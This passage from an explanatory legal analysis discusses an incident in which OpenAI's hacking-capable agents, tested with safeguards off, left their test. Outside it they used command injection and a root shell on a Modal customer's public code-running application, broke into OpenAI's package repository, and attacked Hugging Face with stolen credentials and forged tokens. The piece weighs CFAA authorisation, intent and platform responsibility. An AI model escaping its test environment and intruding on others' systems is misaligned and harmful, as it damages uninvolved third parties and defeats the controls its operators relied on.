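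Modal's responsibility depends partly on what it had told its customers. By 27 November, Modal's security page had a table dividing responsibilities. Under it, customers decide which endpoints to expose and how to authenticate them, and should run untrusted code with outbound restrictions and time limits, while Modal provides the isolation and the controls. The June version was mostly about backups and availability, with only a general instruction to use measures such as encryption and access controls. The technical pages already explained the relevant settings in June, but Modal's clearest statement that customers were responsible for them seems to have come after the incident.

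Modal's *Software as a Service Agreement* (2026), in force since May, is less clear. It forbids customers to allow any third party "direct access to or use of the Service". Modal could argue that an application open to anyone's code broke this rule, but the rule presumably allows outsiders to use the platform through a customer's application, since many customers build public products on Modal. The agreement also lets Modal suspend a customer, without notice in an emergency, so Modal had the power to shut the application down once it knew of the attack. It limits each side's liability to a year's fees, but only for claims between Modal and the customer, so the limit would not apply to a claim by Hugging Face, which is not a party. The unnamed customer may have had a different contract.

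There are good reasons to make customers responsible for their own configuration. Many endpoints have to be public, such as those behind ordinary websites, and Modal can't easily tell which ones are public by mistake. Running code that users submit can also be a legitimate service, as on the programming teacher's website. To judge each application, Modal would have to inspect code that it has promised not to read. The customer knows what the application is for and can change the settings in minutes.

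These settings also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in them. A customer has little reason to spend time protecting companies it has never dealt with. Modal could reduce this risk without reading anyone's code, for example by showing a warning when a public Web Function starts a sandbox with unrestricted outbound access and asking the developer to confirm that this is intended. Some legitimate services would trigger the warning, but confirming it would take little effort.

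Modal had accepted part of this argument before the incident, when it made its newer Servers and Endpoints private by default. Changing the default for Web Functions would be harder because it could break existing public applications, but adding a warning would not break them. The customer was mainly responsible for the exposure, but Modal could reasonably have done more to prevent it.

### Whether the agents had authorisation

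The main US law on hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits, among other things, intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The act also covers people who exceed their authorised access, but it doesn't define "without authorization", which makes an open endpoint a difficult case.

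In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. He was entitled to use the database for police work, and the Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and written policies can too.

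By this reasoning, sending an ordinary program to the Modal customer's application was probably not unauthorised, because the application accepted code from anyone. A federal appeals court similarly found in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting data from public web pages was probably not access without authorisation. However, a court might treat running code on someone's computer differently from reading public pages.

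Command injection and the root shell are harder to defend. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, the graduate student behind the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread through the early internet in 1988. The worm got into computers partly through services that accepted messages from outsiders, and the court held that Morris had not used those services for their intended function. Unlike those services, the Modal customer's application was intended to run submitted code, but not to run commands inserted into a field for a file's location or to give strangers a lasting shell.

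The CyberGym key could also matter, because if the agents used another person's key to get into a protected part of the application, they entered an area that was closed to them. If they never needed the key, a prosecutor would have to rely on the injection, the shell and the later use of the container. Owners can also withdraw permission. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an appeals court held in 2016 that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had agreed to it. But there is no sign that Modal or its customer told the agents or OpenAI to stop before the agents lost access on 13 July.

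The attack on Hugging Face is much easier to classify as unauthorised, since the agents used stolen credentials and forged access tokens. But that does not settle whether their first use of the Modal customer's application was unauthorised.

### Intent when an AI agent acts

Even if the access was unauthorised, it would be a crime only if someone intended it. A court can't convict a language model, so a prosecutor would have to connect the access to OpenAI or its staff. OpenAI told its agents to attack assigned targets inside a test, and nobody is known to have wanted them to access anything at Modal. Alston & Bird (2026) distinguished the incident from earlier AI-assisted hacking, in which people had given malicious instructions and remained involved to some extent.

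*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that OpenAI could still be liable, because one part of the act covers recklessly causing damage. It suggests that a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI's earlier warnings would strengthen this argument. But the provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, even if the damage that follows is merely reckless. *AI Gone Rogue* acknowledges that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

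They also cite a 2021 case in which Porsche had sent cars a software update that caused unintended damage. A court found that the owner had adequately alleged intent. But Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, whereas OpenAI did not mean to send anything to Modal's customer.

A more recent ruling offers OpenAI little protection. On 4 August 2026, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on users' behalf, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The user's own browser contacted Amazon, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In the Modal case, no outside user directed the agents, and OpenAI operated both the agents and the computers they started from, so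 it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that somebody else accessed the application. OpenAI could still argue that it had not intended the access.

Schneier, a security expert, asked in August why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the act, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which he called another "experiment that escaped the lab". The main difference is that Morris released a program designed to enter other people's computers, although he did not mean it to do so much damage, while OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test. Schneier's comparison is stronger as an argument that OpenAI was careless than as a reading of the act, particularly because OpenAI resumed testing after agents had broken into its package repository.

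Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the attorney general must prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally. This could make a prosecution more likely, but an executive order cannot remove the statute's requirement of intent. Above the Law reported that Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement. There are no publicly known charges over the Modal episode or official inquiries into Modal or its customer.

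The customer or Modal could also sue OpenAI under the act. They would face the same problem of intent, and would usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Neither has published its costs. Hugging Face would have little basis under the act for suing the customer, because leaving an application open is not accessing someone else's computer. The act also bars claims for negligently designed software, so a case against the customer or Modal for carelessness would have to rest on other law.
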